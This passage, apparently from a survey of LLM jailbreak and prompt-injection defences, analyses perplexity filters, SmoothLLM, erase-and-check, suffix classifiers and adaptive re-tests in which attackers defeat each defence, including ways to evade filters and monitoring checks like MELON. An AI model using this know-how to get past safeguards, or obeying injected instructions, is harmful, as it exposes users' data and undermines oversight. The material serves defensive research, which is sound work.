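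But automated attacks on text are still far less reliable than attacks on images. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) optimised GCG suffixes to work across 25 harmful requests and tested them on 13 open models. Six of these models were trained on comparisons between better and worse answers, as most commercial chatbots are. Suffixes made on other models had almost no effect on these six. Optimising suffixes directly on one of them, Llama-2-13B-Chat, for up to 24 hours raised the success rate by only four percentage points on average. AutoDAN and BEAST attacks also transferred poorly.

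Image classifiers of similar age offered no such resistance unless someone had trained them for it. So, judging by these three attacks, text optimisation has not had the general breakthrough that Jain and colleagues had in mind. The lack of one has mattered less than they expected, because an attacker can write a readable jailbreak or ask another language model to write it.

Google DeepMind tested several defences for its Gemini 2.0 model, including a perplexity filter. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who plants instructions in a calendar invitation to make the model reveal the user's passport number. The team set the filter to flag 1% of harmless text. Their best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, although they had created it without taking the filter into account. Two of their three attack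 methods wrote natural-language instructions, with no unusual rise in perplexity. They expected the filter to help only against the third, which adds random-looking tokens.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested a perplexity detector on 100 jailbreaks from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub. Many used role play or invented scenarios. The detector flagged none of them at any of five thresholds for any of six open models. The resulting 3,000 records contain each of the 100 prompts 30 times.

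The prompts were also fairly weak. Four of the six models refused all of them without any defence, so most of the prompts that the detector missed would have done no harm. The study's success rates are also noisy. On Microsoft's Phi-4, the rate was 24% without the detector and 11% with it, even though the detector never flagged anything.

Pratap and colleagues point out that Alon and Kamfonas had limited their method to statistically unusual text, so readable jailbreaks were outside its scope. The filters depended on the assumption that GCG would struggle to produce text that was both fluent and effective, which has held up reasonably well. They also depended on attackers continuing to use something like GCG, which was a weak assumption even in 2023 because hand-written jailbreaks already existed.

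### Perplexity as a limit on the attacker

Perplexity may be more useful for describing attacks than for stopping them. Image researchers can use the perturbation budget ε to compare attacks and defences on equal terms, but language-model researchers had no agreed equivalent. Some attacks used a few readable sentences and others a string of symbols, and the computation they needed varied enormously.

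Boreiko and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, propose limiting perplexity and counting the attacker's computation. They argue that perplexity had already become an unofficial constraint, since attackers had to get past filters like the one Jain and colleagues tested. But perplexity scores from different language models are not comparable, and it is hard to see why a large network assigns a low probability to a particular phrase.

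They therefore calculate perplexity with an n-gram model, which simply counts how often short sequences of tokens occur in a huge collection of text. For pairs of tokens, the basic estimate is

p(x_t | x_{t−1}) = C(x_{t−1}, x_t) / C(x_{t−1})

where C is the number of times that the token or pair appears in the collection. If a prompt scores badly, anyone can look up which pairs are responsible. The score also stays the same whichever language model is under attack.

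Boreiko and colleagues then adapted well-known attacks to stay within the limit. The attacks still succeeded, but less often than earlier work had reported, and they needed more computation. Attacks that search over tokens, such as GCG, outperformed those that use another language model to write the jailbreak. This partly answers the question Jain and colleagues had left open, because it shows that a token search can satisfy at least one kind of fluency limit and still work. However, an n-gram model scores only short sequences, so a suffix can pass without making sense as a whole.

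Unlike the ε used for images, this limit can be enforced by the defender. A company that runs a chatbot can calculate the perplexity of every prompt and reject those above the limit, whereas a defender who receives an altered photograph doesn't have the original and so cannot check how much the attacker has changed it. However, jailbreaks that people write in plain language already fall within the limit. The threat model therefore makes it easier to compare optimised attacks but is of little help in stopping a persuasive writer.

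### The cost of an attack

The perplexity filter meets Jain and colleagues' standard of making attacks require more computation, at least for an attacker who uses GCG. Their informed attack did worse than the original attack on the same computing budget, and Boreiko and colleagues also found that attacks needed more computation.

However, attackers can choose a cheaper method. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 creating a highly successful attack on an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. One of their natural-language methods generally needed no more than a few thousand queries, compared with about 256,000 trial runs for GCG. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the attacks had different goals and a trial run is not the same as a query. Still, a filter that rejects gibberish adds little or nothing to the cost of a readable attack, and the jailbreaks that Pratap and colleagues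 collected were free to copy.

### A cheap first check

The case for using perplexity as a first check is stronger. *SoK* (2025), which compares systems that screen prompts and answers, lists the perplexity filter among four that add negligible delay. Most of the others added up to half a second. GCG's code is public, so a company might reasonably want a quick way to catch people who run it unchanged.

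A perplexity filter would not be enough on its own. *DecipherGuard* (2025) tested three existing safeguards, including a perplexity filter, on a mixture of jailbreaks and found that the safeguards stopped between 29% and 57% of them. False alarms are also a problem, especially for people who write in languages other than English or paste code into their prompts. Sending flagged prompts to a slower, more accurate check would reduce the harm, as Jain and colleagues suggested. The filter may add little protection for models like the six that resisted suffixes in tests by Meade and colleagues, although those tests did not use suffixes tailored to a single request, which are stronger.

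Researchers still use the idea. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* uses token probabilities to find individual suspicious tokens instead of judging the whole prompt. *Broken-Token* (2025) calls perplexity the classical approach and proposes counting characters per token instead. Tokenisers usually keep common words whole and break strange strings into small pieces, so disguised text tends to have fewer characters per token. This check needs only a tokeniser, so it takes even less computation than perplexity.

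*SelfGrader* (2026) uses the filter from Jain and colleagues as a baseline. Use as a baseline is weaker evidence of lasting value, because researchers often keep comparing new methods with an old one long after anyone would choose to deploy it.

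## Perturbing or erasing the tokens of a suffix

Unlike perplexity filters, which look for strange text, two other defences from 2023 are meant to undo a suffix's effect. SmoothLLM runs the model on several randomly altered copies of the prompt, and erase-and-check deletes tokens from the end of the prompt to try to uncover the original request. Both have mathematical guarantees, but SmoothLLM's depends on an artefact, the fragility of optimised suffixes, while erase-and-check's holds for any suffix up to a chosen length.

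### A vote over damaged copies

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) noticed in *SMOOTHLLM* that GCG suffixes stop working when a few of their characters change. The original suffixes succeeded on 98% of harmful requests to Vicuna and 51% of those to Llama 2. When they changed a random 10% of the characters in each suffix, some kinds of change cut the success rate below 1%.

This fragility is an artefact because a jailbreak can succeed without it. A model can usually still follow a persuasive request that contains a few typing errors.

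SmoothLLM uses the fragility in four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. Change a random q% of the characters in each copy.
3. Run the model on every copy and check whether each answer is a jailbreak.
4. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, return one of them. Otherwise, return one of the others.

SmoothLLM tests three kinds of change. A swap replaces scattered characters with random ones, an insertion adds random characters, and a patch replaces a run of neighbouring characters. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt because the defence cannot detect where a suffix begins, or whether there is one. Its voting step comes from randomised smoothing for images.

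### Success rates, cost and loss of quality

Robey and colleagues compared SmoothLLM with a perplexity filter on a standard set of harmful requests. SmoothLLM made ten copies of each prompt and changed 5% of the characters in each copy. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | Model | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Vicuna | 58% | 1% | 1% |
| GCG | Llama 2 | 2% | 0% | 1% |
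| GCG | GPT-3.5 | 34% | 1% | 1% |
| GCG | GPT-4 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | Vicuna | 82% | 81% | 47% |
| PAIR | Llama 2 | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| PAIR | GPT-3.5 | 76% | 15% | 12% |
| PAIR | GPT-4 | 50% | 43% | 25% |

The two defences worked equally well against GCG. SmoothLLM did better against PAIR, whose prompts are readable, but PAIR still succeeded on nearly half of the requests to Vicuna. SmoothLLM also cut the success rates of two other suffix attacks, RandomSearch and AmpleGCG, to almost zero. Robey and colleagues' most prominent results are somewhat flattering, because they tried many combinations of N and q and reported the best.

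The defence runs the model N times for every prompt, once on each altered copy. With just two copies and 10% of the characters swapped, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. Ten copies took a little over four seconds per prompt on the team's hardware, while GCG took at least 90 minutes to find one suffix.

Damaging every prompt also makes ordinary answers worse. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning with two options per question. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed in a patch, Llama 2's score fell from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. Swaps did more harm, lowering the scores to 64.3% and 66.1%. On OpenBookQA, a science test with four options, swaps lowered Llama 2's score from 33.8% to 24.8%, about the same as guessing.

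To reduce this loss, the team proposed a variant that, according to the paper, returns the model's answer to the undamaged prompt when the vote finds no jailbreak. That rule would return the answer the attacker wanted whenever the damaged copies had stopped the attack, so the paper probably has the two cases reversed. The reported results make more sense with the cases swapped, since the variant restored full performance on an instruction-following test and attacks succeeded about as rarely as before.

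Changing too many characters also makes the test for a jailbreak unreliable. In the main GCG experiments, an answer counted as a jailbreak unless it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". When 20% of the characters were changed, the model sometimes replied that the question made no sense, which counted as a jailbreak.

Robey and colleagues did consider an attacker who knows about SmoothLLM. GCG cannot attack SmoothLLM directly because it cannot compute a gradient through random character changes and a vote. Averaging the gradients of the altered copies also fails, because the copies often split into different numbers of tokens. They therefore ran GCG against a substitute for SmoothLLM that changes whole tokens instead of characters. The resulting suffixes worked no better against SmoothLLM than ordinary GCG suffixes.

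This is only weak evidence that SmoothLLM resists informed attackers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had defeated image defences that were both random and non-differentiable. GCG uses gradients only to shortlist candidates, so an attacker could also do without them and choose candidates by running the model on perturbed copies of the prompt.

### The k-unstable assumption

SmoothLLM's guarantee concerns a harmful request G followed by a suffix S that jailbreaks the model. Robey and colleagues call S k-unstable if, for every other suffix S′ of the same length,

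JB([G; S′]) = 0 ⇔ d_H(S, S′) ≥ k

Here JB is 1 if the model's answer is a jailbreak and 0 otherwise, and d_H counts the positions at which the two suffixes differ. In other words, the attack always fails after k or more character changes and always works after fewer.

Let α be the probability that one damaged copy disrupts the attack. The copies are independent, so the vote behaves like N tosses of a biased coin. The probability that the defence works is

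Σ_{t=⌈N/2⌉}^{N} C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^{N−t}

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, at least five must disrupt the attack, because a tie counts in the defender's favour.

- If α = 0.8, the chance that four or fewer copies disrupt the attack is 0.6%, so the defence works about 99% of the time.
- If α = 0.4, that chance is 63%, so the defence works about 37% of the time.

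More copies help only when α is above one half. At α = 0.4, two copies would work 64% of the time, more often than ten copies would.

Under the assumption, α is the probability that at least k of the changed characters fall in the suffix. Suppose the prompt has m characters, m_S of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM swaps M. Then

α ≈ Σ_{i=k}^{min(M, m_S)} C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)

The formula is approximate because a random replacement occasionally matches the original character. (The formula in the SmoothLLM paper has C(M, i) in place of C(m_S, i), which gives probabilities that do not add up to one.)

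Robey and colleagues' attacks on Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, including a suffix of 96. The table applies the guarantee to a prompt of that size with ten copies, and accounts for replacement characters that occasionally match the originals.

| Changes needed to break the suffix (k) | Characters changed per copy | α | Probability that the defence works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 (5%) | 0.99 | Over 99.9% |
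| 5 | 8 (5%) | 0.51 | 66% |
| 8 | 8 (5%) | 0.01 | Almost 0% |
| 8 | 16 (10%) | 0.79 | 99% |

The first three rows have the same defence and prompt length and differ only in how fragile the suffix is, yet the guarantee falls from near certainty to almost nothing. The defender can change more characters, which reduces quality further, but does not know how fragile the next attack will be. Randomised smoothing for images does not require the defender to know this about an attack.

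Taken literally, the assumption is also easy to refute, because it requires every suffix that differs from S in at least k places to fail. If GCG finds another working suffix of the same length for the same request, and it differs from S in at least k places, then S is not k-unstable.

The definition also leaves the request G intact, whereas SmoothLLM perturbs it too. This could matter because Jain and colleagues found that splitting the tokens of plain harmful requests made Vicuna slightly more likely to comply.

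### The probabilistic certificate of 2025

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna models with 7 billion parameters. They attacked the models with GCG and PAIR, changed different numbers of characters, and measured how often the attacks still worked. The success rate fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with swaps, it roughly followed

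success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

so about 1.3% of attempts would succeed however many characters changed.

They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if

Pr[JB(Q) = 1 | d_H(S, S′) ≥ k] ≤ ε

where Q is a randomly damaged copy of the prompt and S′ is the suffix in that copy. Copies with at least k changes in the suffix may now succeed, but with probability no greater than ε. If P_k is the probability that a copy has that many changes, then

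α ≥ (1 − ε) · P_k

The rest of the calculation is the same. Setting ε to zero removes the allowance for copies that still succeed.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra describe the original assumption as overly conservative, but that is true only for copies with fewer than k changes, some of which also disrupt the attack. The assumption is too optimistic about copies with more changes, and the new version lowers the guaranteed figure for those.

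In their example, an organisation wants the defence to work at least 95% of the time and accepts ε = 0.05. The fitted curve falls below 5% at k = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, changing 10% of the characters puts at least six changes in the suffix about 98% of the time. That makes α at least 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93. They recommend ten copies, although their formula gives 99.5% with only two.

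The calculation is weak because ε is defined for a single suffix, but the fitted curve averages over many requests. Suppose one suffix in 20 survived all changes and the other 19 never did. The average success rate would be 5%, as required, but the vote would fail every time on the surviving suffix, however many copies the defender used.

The curve also describes only known attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say defenders must refit it for each model and attack, and their threat model excludes an attacker who adapts the suffix to the damaged copies. Their result estimates how well SmoothLLM will work against an attack someone has already measured, so it is not a certificate in the usual sense.

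### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proves a guarantee that doesn't depend on adversarial suffixes being fragile. Its defence uses a safety filter, a model that labels a prompt as harmful or safe. Such a filter is easy to fool on its own. GCG suffixes of only 12 tokens reduced one filter's detection rate to zero.

Erase-and-check runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two tokens, and so on up to d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

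The proof takes three steps. Let P be a harmful request that the filter flags, and let the attacker add a suffix of length ℓ ≤ d.

1. One of the versions that erase-and-check tests is the attacked prompt without its last ℓ tokens, which is P.
2. The filter flags P, so erase-and-check rejects the attacked prompt.
3. Therefore, on any set of harmful requests, erase-and-check catches at least as large a share with suffixes attached as the filter catches without them.

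Knowing everything about the filter and spending unlimited computation on the suffix doesn't help the attacker, because the filter also checks a version of the prompt with the suffix erased. Calculating the guaranteed detection rate requires no attacks, only running the filter on plain harmful requests.

Kumar and colleagues tested two filters: Llama 2, which they instructed to classify prompts, and DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that they trained for the task. The reported accuracy on safe prompts is for d = 20.

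| Filter | Guaranteed detection of harmful prompts | Safe prompts labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 92% | 97% |
| DistilBERT | 100% | 98% |

These figures come from an easy test. Kumar and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write the safe prompts, which include questions about supply and demand and the life of Marie Curie. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a set of 520 requests in which Robey and colleagues counted 24 for instructions on building a bomb. Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on 400 of these requests and tested it on the other 120, so near-duplicates probably appeared in both sets. The theorem still holds for more varied requests, but the guaranteed rate would be whatever the filter achieved on them.

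Erase-and-check also gives the filter many chances to flag a safe prompt by mistake, because it checks many shortened versions of each prompt. Deleting the last word of "How do I build a bomb shelter?", for example, leaves a question that looks harmful. To reduce such errors, DistilBERT was trained to label shortened versions of safe prompts as safe.

One flagged version is enough because attackers want harmful prompts to look safe and have little reason to make safe ones look harmful. Kumar and colleagues compared this rule with a majority vote among the shortened prompts, as in randomised smoothing. The vote could guarantee detection only for suffixes of up to d/2 tokens, because part of a longer suffix would remain in most versions.

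### Tokens added anywhere in the prompt

The same proof works when the added tokens are elsewhere in the prompt, provided that erase-and-check tests every possible deletion. The number of checks grows quickly. AdvBench requests average about 15 tokens, so a typical request with 20 added tokens has about 35. The table shows how many versions the filter would have to check.

| Position of the added tokens | Maximum number of added tokens | Versions to check in a 35-token prompt |
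|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 511 |
| Scattered anywhere | 6 | About 2 million |
| Scattered anywhere | 20 | More than 17 billion |

For a prompt of n tokens, the number of versions is d + 1 for suffixes and at most about n · d for a single block. For scattered tokens it is

Σ_{i=0}^{d} C(n, i)

which grows roughly as n^d when d is small. With DistilBERT as the filter, checking an ordinary prompt for scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds for up to two tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six.

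Kumar and colleagues also tested faster versions without the guarantee. One version checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts. For suffixes, it caught more than 90% of GCG attacks in under 0.03 seconds. Another version repeatedly deletes the token whose removal makes the rest of the prompt look most harmful. With nine deletions, it caught over 94% of attacks with suffixes of up to 20 tokens.

### What each guarantee assumes

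SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that an attack fails after a few character changes. The only way to check this is to test attacks, and a new attack may behave differently. Erase-and-check's guarantee assumes limits on the position and number of added tokens. The defender chooses those limits in advance, and anyone can tell whether an attack falls within them.

The position and length of a GCG suffix are artefacts too, since a jailbreak doesn't have to end with 20 extra tokens. But erase-and-check covers every suffix of up to d tokens, including fluent English that would pass a perplexity filter. If an attacker uses d + 1 tokens, the defender can restore the guarantee by checking one more version of the prompt, although each extra check adds to the risk of rejecting a harmless prompt.

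### Why ordinary prose escapes both guarantees

Suppose an attacker rewrites a request for bomb-making instructions as a scene in a spy thriller. SmoothLLM has no separate suffix to break, and the model can understand the scene despite scattered typing errors. SmoothLLM would have to damage the text until the model could no longer understand it, which would also ruin ordinary prompts. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that as they changed more characters, PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off at a higher value. They attribute this to PAIR's reliance on meaning, whereas GCG needs an exact string. SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success rate in Robey and colleagues' tests, but its theorem doesn't explain that result.

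Erase-and-check's guarantee fails for a different reason. Its proof requires the original request to reappear once the defence has deleted the right tokens. The spy-thriller version uses different words, so no deletion will produce the plain request. The filter may still recognise the scene as harmful, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. Kumar and colleagues leave attacks that change the harmful request itself for future work.

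If the attacker instead places the plain request word for word in the middle of a story, deletion could in principle recover it. But the defence would have to delete a long block on each side, so the number of versions to check grows roughly with the square of n · d. Even a story of a few hundred tokens could require billions of checks.

### Adversarial Suffix Filtering

Researchers kept building defences specifically for suffixes. In *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) reasoned that if AmpleGCG could train a language model to write working suffixes, suffixes must share a pattern that another model could learn to recognise.

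Their system splits a prompt into sentence-like segments and uses BERT, a small language model, to classify each one as ordinary text or part of a suffix. It deletes the suspicious segments and passes the rest to the chatbot, which should then refuse the plain harmful request. They collected about 419,000 suffixes from GCG, AmpleGCG and its improved version, AmpleGCG-plus, and paired each with an ordinary instruction. They trained the classifier on roughly 70% of the suffixes and kept the rest for validation and testing.

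To test the system, they generated 20 suffixes for each harmful request and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked.

| Model | Source of the suffixes | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | AmpleGCG | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 | AmpleGCG-plus | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | AmpleGCG | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4 | AmpleGCG-plus | 18.4% | 3.9% |

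According to the abstract, the filter reduces attack success to below 4%, but this doesn't match the GPT-3.5 result. In one failure, the filter removed most of a suffix but left the words "involves grammar" after a request about teaching children to use firearms, and those two words were enough to make GPT-3.5 comply.

The filter's main attraction is that it requires little extra computation. It adds two small models with about 387 million parameters in total, and the chatbot still runs only once. Accuracy on ordinary tasks changed little in most tests but fell by up to 5.1% in one. Khachaturov and Mullins object that SmoothLLM needs up to 20 runs and that erase-and-check runs the protected model repeatedly, requiring exponential computation. Their objection to SmoothLLM is fair, but erase-and-check runs a separate filter, which can be small, and for suffixes its computation grows only in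 proportion to d.

Adversarial Suffix Filtering is fast but offers no guarantee. It also relies more directly on an artefact than erase-and-check does, because it is trained to recognise known suffixes. Khachaturov and Mullins acknowledge that it may miss hand-written attacks without a recognisable suffix. They tested two tricks that use repetition to get past perplexity filters, and the filter cut their success rate on GPT-3.5 from about 80% to between 16% and 18%. But the suffixes in their main test came from the same family of generators as the training data, and they didn't try to optimise new ones against the classifier.

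## Language-model defences re-tested by attackers who know them

Most of the defences described so far were tested only in ways their designers chose, which for language models often meant the GCG attack. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve published defences with attackers who could adapt to each one, and all twelve failed. Some of these defences did not look for traces of a known attack, so the study is relevant to whether reliance on artefacts is the only reason defences fail or one of several.

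### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

The twelve defences fall into four groups. Prompting defences add text to the model's prompt. Training defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. Filters are separate classifiers that block suspicious inputs or outputs. Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check and rely on the attacker not knowing its details.

The team tested two of the defences against jailbreaks, using the harmful requests in HarmBench, and the other ten against prompt injections. For eight of those ten they used AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents (language models that can act through tools such as email and calendars). Each test gives the agent an ordinary task and hides a malicious instruction in something the agent has to read.

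There were four kinds of attacker:

- The gradient attacker ran GCG, but only against one defence, RPO.
- The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that learned from rewards to write better attacks. It received the part of each paper that explains the defence.
- The search attacker used a language model to revise its own earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

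| Group | Defence | How it works | Attack success in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Over 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds protective text optimised against jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
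| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 100% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | 90% or more |
| Filters | PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden task | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
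| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the agent again on a different task and compares its actions | 95% |

Nasr and colleagues warn that these figures can't be compared across defences, because they followed each defence's original test where they could. They also chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence.

### One defence from each group

*Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) introduced robust prompt optimisation (RPO). Like GCG, RPO uses gradients to find a suffix, but the developer adds this one to the prompt to make the model answer harmlessly. Zhou, Li and Wang reported that it cut the success rate of 20 jailbreaks on the open model Starling-7B from 84% to 8.66%, and that it withstood adaptive attacks. In the re-test, the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient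 attacker 96%. RPO's designers had assumed that a suffix tuned on one collection of jailbreaks would also stop others. It stopped some new jailbreaks in their own tests, but in the re-test it rarely stopped attacks written to defeat it.

Meta SecAlign is a fine-tuned version of the open model Llama-3.3-70B. Its designers reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's static prompt injections, but the search attacker reached 96% with new ones.

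PIGuard is a small classifier trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. With PIGuard protecting Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, AgentDojo's standard static attack never succeeded, but the search attacker succeeded 71% of the time. The filter depends on malicious text looking malicious on its own, but a request to send an email or delete a file may be normal in one context and an attack in another. A stricter filter would block more harmless text, and PIGuard already blocked a lot. With it, the agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74% without any defence.

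MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If both runs take the same action, MELON flags the action as coming from an injected instruction. This works only if the injection takes effect whatever the agent's task is. The search attacker found injections that took effect only during the user's real task, and it succeeded up to 95% of the time.

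### Search power and knowledge of the defence

Against MELON, the attacker gained more from searching harder than from knowing the defence. On Llama-3.3-70B, the static attack succeeded 23% of the time. The search attacker succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% with full details, so search added 53 percentage points and knowledge of the defence added 19. Similarly, the attacks that worked against the prompting defences were of the same kinds as those that worked without them.

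Static tests can also make a defence look effective when the model itself resisted the attack. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini even with no defence, so a useless defence tested on that model would have appeared to give perfect protection. The search attacker succeeded against the same undefended model 75% of the time. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack succeeded 30% of the time with no defence and 26% with PromptGuard, so this filter did little even against a fixed attack.

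Some defences did have an effect under the stronger search. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard reduced it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger search budget would close this gap, which is plausible but untested. Meta SecAlign barely reduced the success rate, from 100% on the original Llama model to 96%, but it raised the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37. Jain and colleagues would count that as a small gain, but slowing an attacker down did not count in the re-test.

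### The human competition

Human entrants solved all 40 of the competition's challenges. They and the search attacker both attempted 29 of the same scenarios. The entrants collectively succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try a scenario and only one had to succeed, while the search had one run. Three individuals attempted every scenario. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored lower than the search.

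The entrants did not know which defence they faced, or whether there was one, so they were not adaptive attackers in the strict sense, which requires knowing the defence's design. But they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions and adjust their next attempt. Their success suggests that keeping the design secret would not have protected these defences from skilled human attackers.

Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. The competition results give this mixed support. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A filter that only blocks text is unlikely to help an attacker, so the rates probably reflect who attempted each challenge and how hard they tried.

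### How many of the twelve depended on an artefact

Seven of the defences learned from examples of known attacks: RPO, the three training defences, Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard. They could therefore have learned properties that those examples share but that a new attack does not need. Model Armor may also have learned from such examples, but Google keeps its design private.

Data Sentinel and MELON look for an effect on the model instead of a pattern in the text. Data Sentinel tells a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the input, and flags the input if the model does not repeat the key. Known injections disrupt this task, and Data Sentinel's designers reported that it missed almost none of them. The re-test produced inputs that passed the check and still redirected the protected model. The disruption is therefore also an artefact of the known attacks, although it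 is much harder to recognise as one than gibberish is.

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching were designed on the assumption that the model would keep to the user's request if the prompt made that request clear enough, so they do not depend on an artefact in the same way. The assumption failed because an injection can pose as a necessary step in the user's request, and the model may then follow the injection to complete the request.

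By this count, seven to ten of the twelve defences depended on an artefact. At least two that did not depend on one failed just as badly.

The count also exposes a problem with the definition. After any successful attack, one can name something that the defence relied on and the attack did without. If that made a defence artefact-based, "artefact-based defences fail" would be true by definition. The claim is informative only when people can identify the artefact before the attack succeeds. They could identify unreadable suffixes as an artefact because readable jailbreaks already existed. It is less clear that anyone could have identified MELON's artefact in advance.

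Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, offer a better test because they excluded defences optimised against a particular attack. Of the four they chose, one used latent-space adversarial training and another used representation rerouting, the technique behind Circuit Breakers. Nasr and colleagues, however, group Circuit Breakers with training on known attacks, so it can be unclear whether a defence is attack-specific.

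Experienced testers tried to get each defended model to comply with 240 harmful requests through ordinary conversation, with up to 30 minutes per attempt. They succeeded on more than 70% of requests against defences whose reported attack success rates were in single digits. On the three open-source defences, their success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined rate of six automated attacks. About 92% of the successful conversations had more than one turn, while the automated attacks all used a single message.

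These defences may not have relied on traces of one particular attack, but their tests all assumed that the attacker would send only one message. Real attackers do not have to respect that limit, just as they do not have to respect the limit on pixel changes used for images. Li and colleagues caution against comparing the figures for human and automated attacks too closely, because the people had more freedom than the programs.

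### Eight defences for agents

Earlier in 2025, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on two small agents, built on Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B. Only perplexity filtering and paraphrasing specifically targeted optimised strings. The others were two detectors, three changes to the prompt and one form of adversarial training. The attackers had full access to the agent and the defence, and adapted GCG or a related algorithm to each defence. Each defence failed more than half the time.

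The team also tested the two defences aimed at optimised strings against both ordinary GCG strings and strings adapted to the defence. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Defence | Agent | Ordinary string | Adapted string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama-3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama-3-8B | 8% | 54% |

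The perplexity filter flagged 65% of the ordinary GCG strings but only about 1% of the adapted ones. The attackers made the adapted strings with AutoDAN, an algorithm that chooses tokens from left to right, which makes the string more fluent. (A different method, which evolves whole sentences, has the same name.) Jain and colleagues had failed to produce strings that were both fluent and successful in 2023, so this is some evidence that the search algorithms have improved. However, Zhan and colleagues used a lenient filter, which measured perplexity over each tool's whole response rather than in short windows and had a threshold high enough to let through every injection without an added string.

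In this experiment, the artefact affected the attacker's method more than whether the attack succeeded. One detector prompted the Vicuna model to judge whether a text contained an injection, so it did not rely on an artefact learned from past attacks. Its detection rate still fell from 34% to zero when the attacker added the detector's answer to the attack's objective, as Carlini and Wagner had done with image detectors.

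The success rates do not isolate the effect of each defence. With no defence in place, injections without an optimised string succeeded against the Llama agent only 9% of the time, so much of the rise to over 50% came from optimising the attack against the agent itself. The team tested each defence alone and suggested that a combination might do better. They did not measure how the defences affected ordinary use.

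### Stacking safeguards

Developers often stack several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose two safeguards let through shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks. If both receive the same inputs, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each lets through 20% and their failures are independent, only 4% of attacks get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 12%.

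*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tests a stack of seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Several were first tested against GCG-style suffixes, but this paper uses two attacks that write readable text. The first recombines fluent sentences from a fixed pool. The second uses a language model that reads the target's answers and rewrites its own prompt. The table shows attack success rates on Vicuna for three of the safeguards: a windowed perplexity filter, a small version of SmoothLLM, and a guard model trained to judge whether prompts and answers are safe.

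| Safeguard | Reused suffix | Recombined sentences | Rewriting by a language model |
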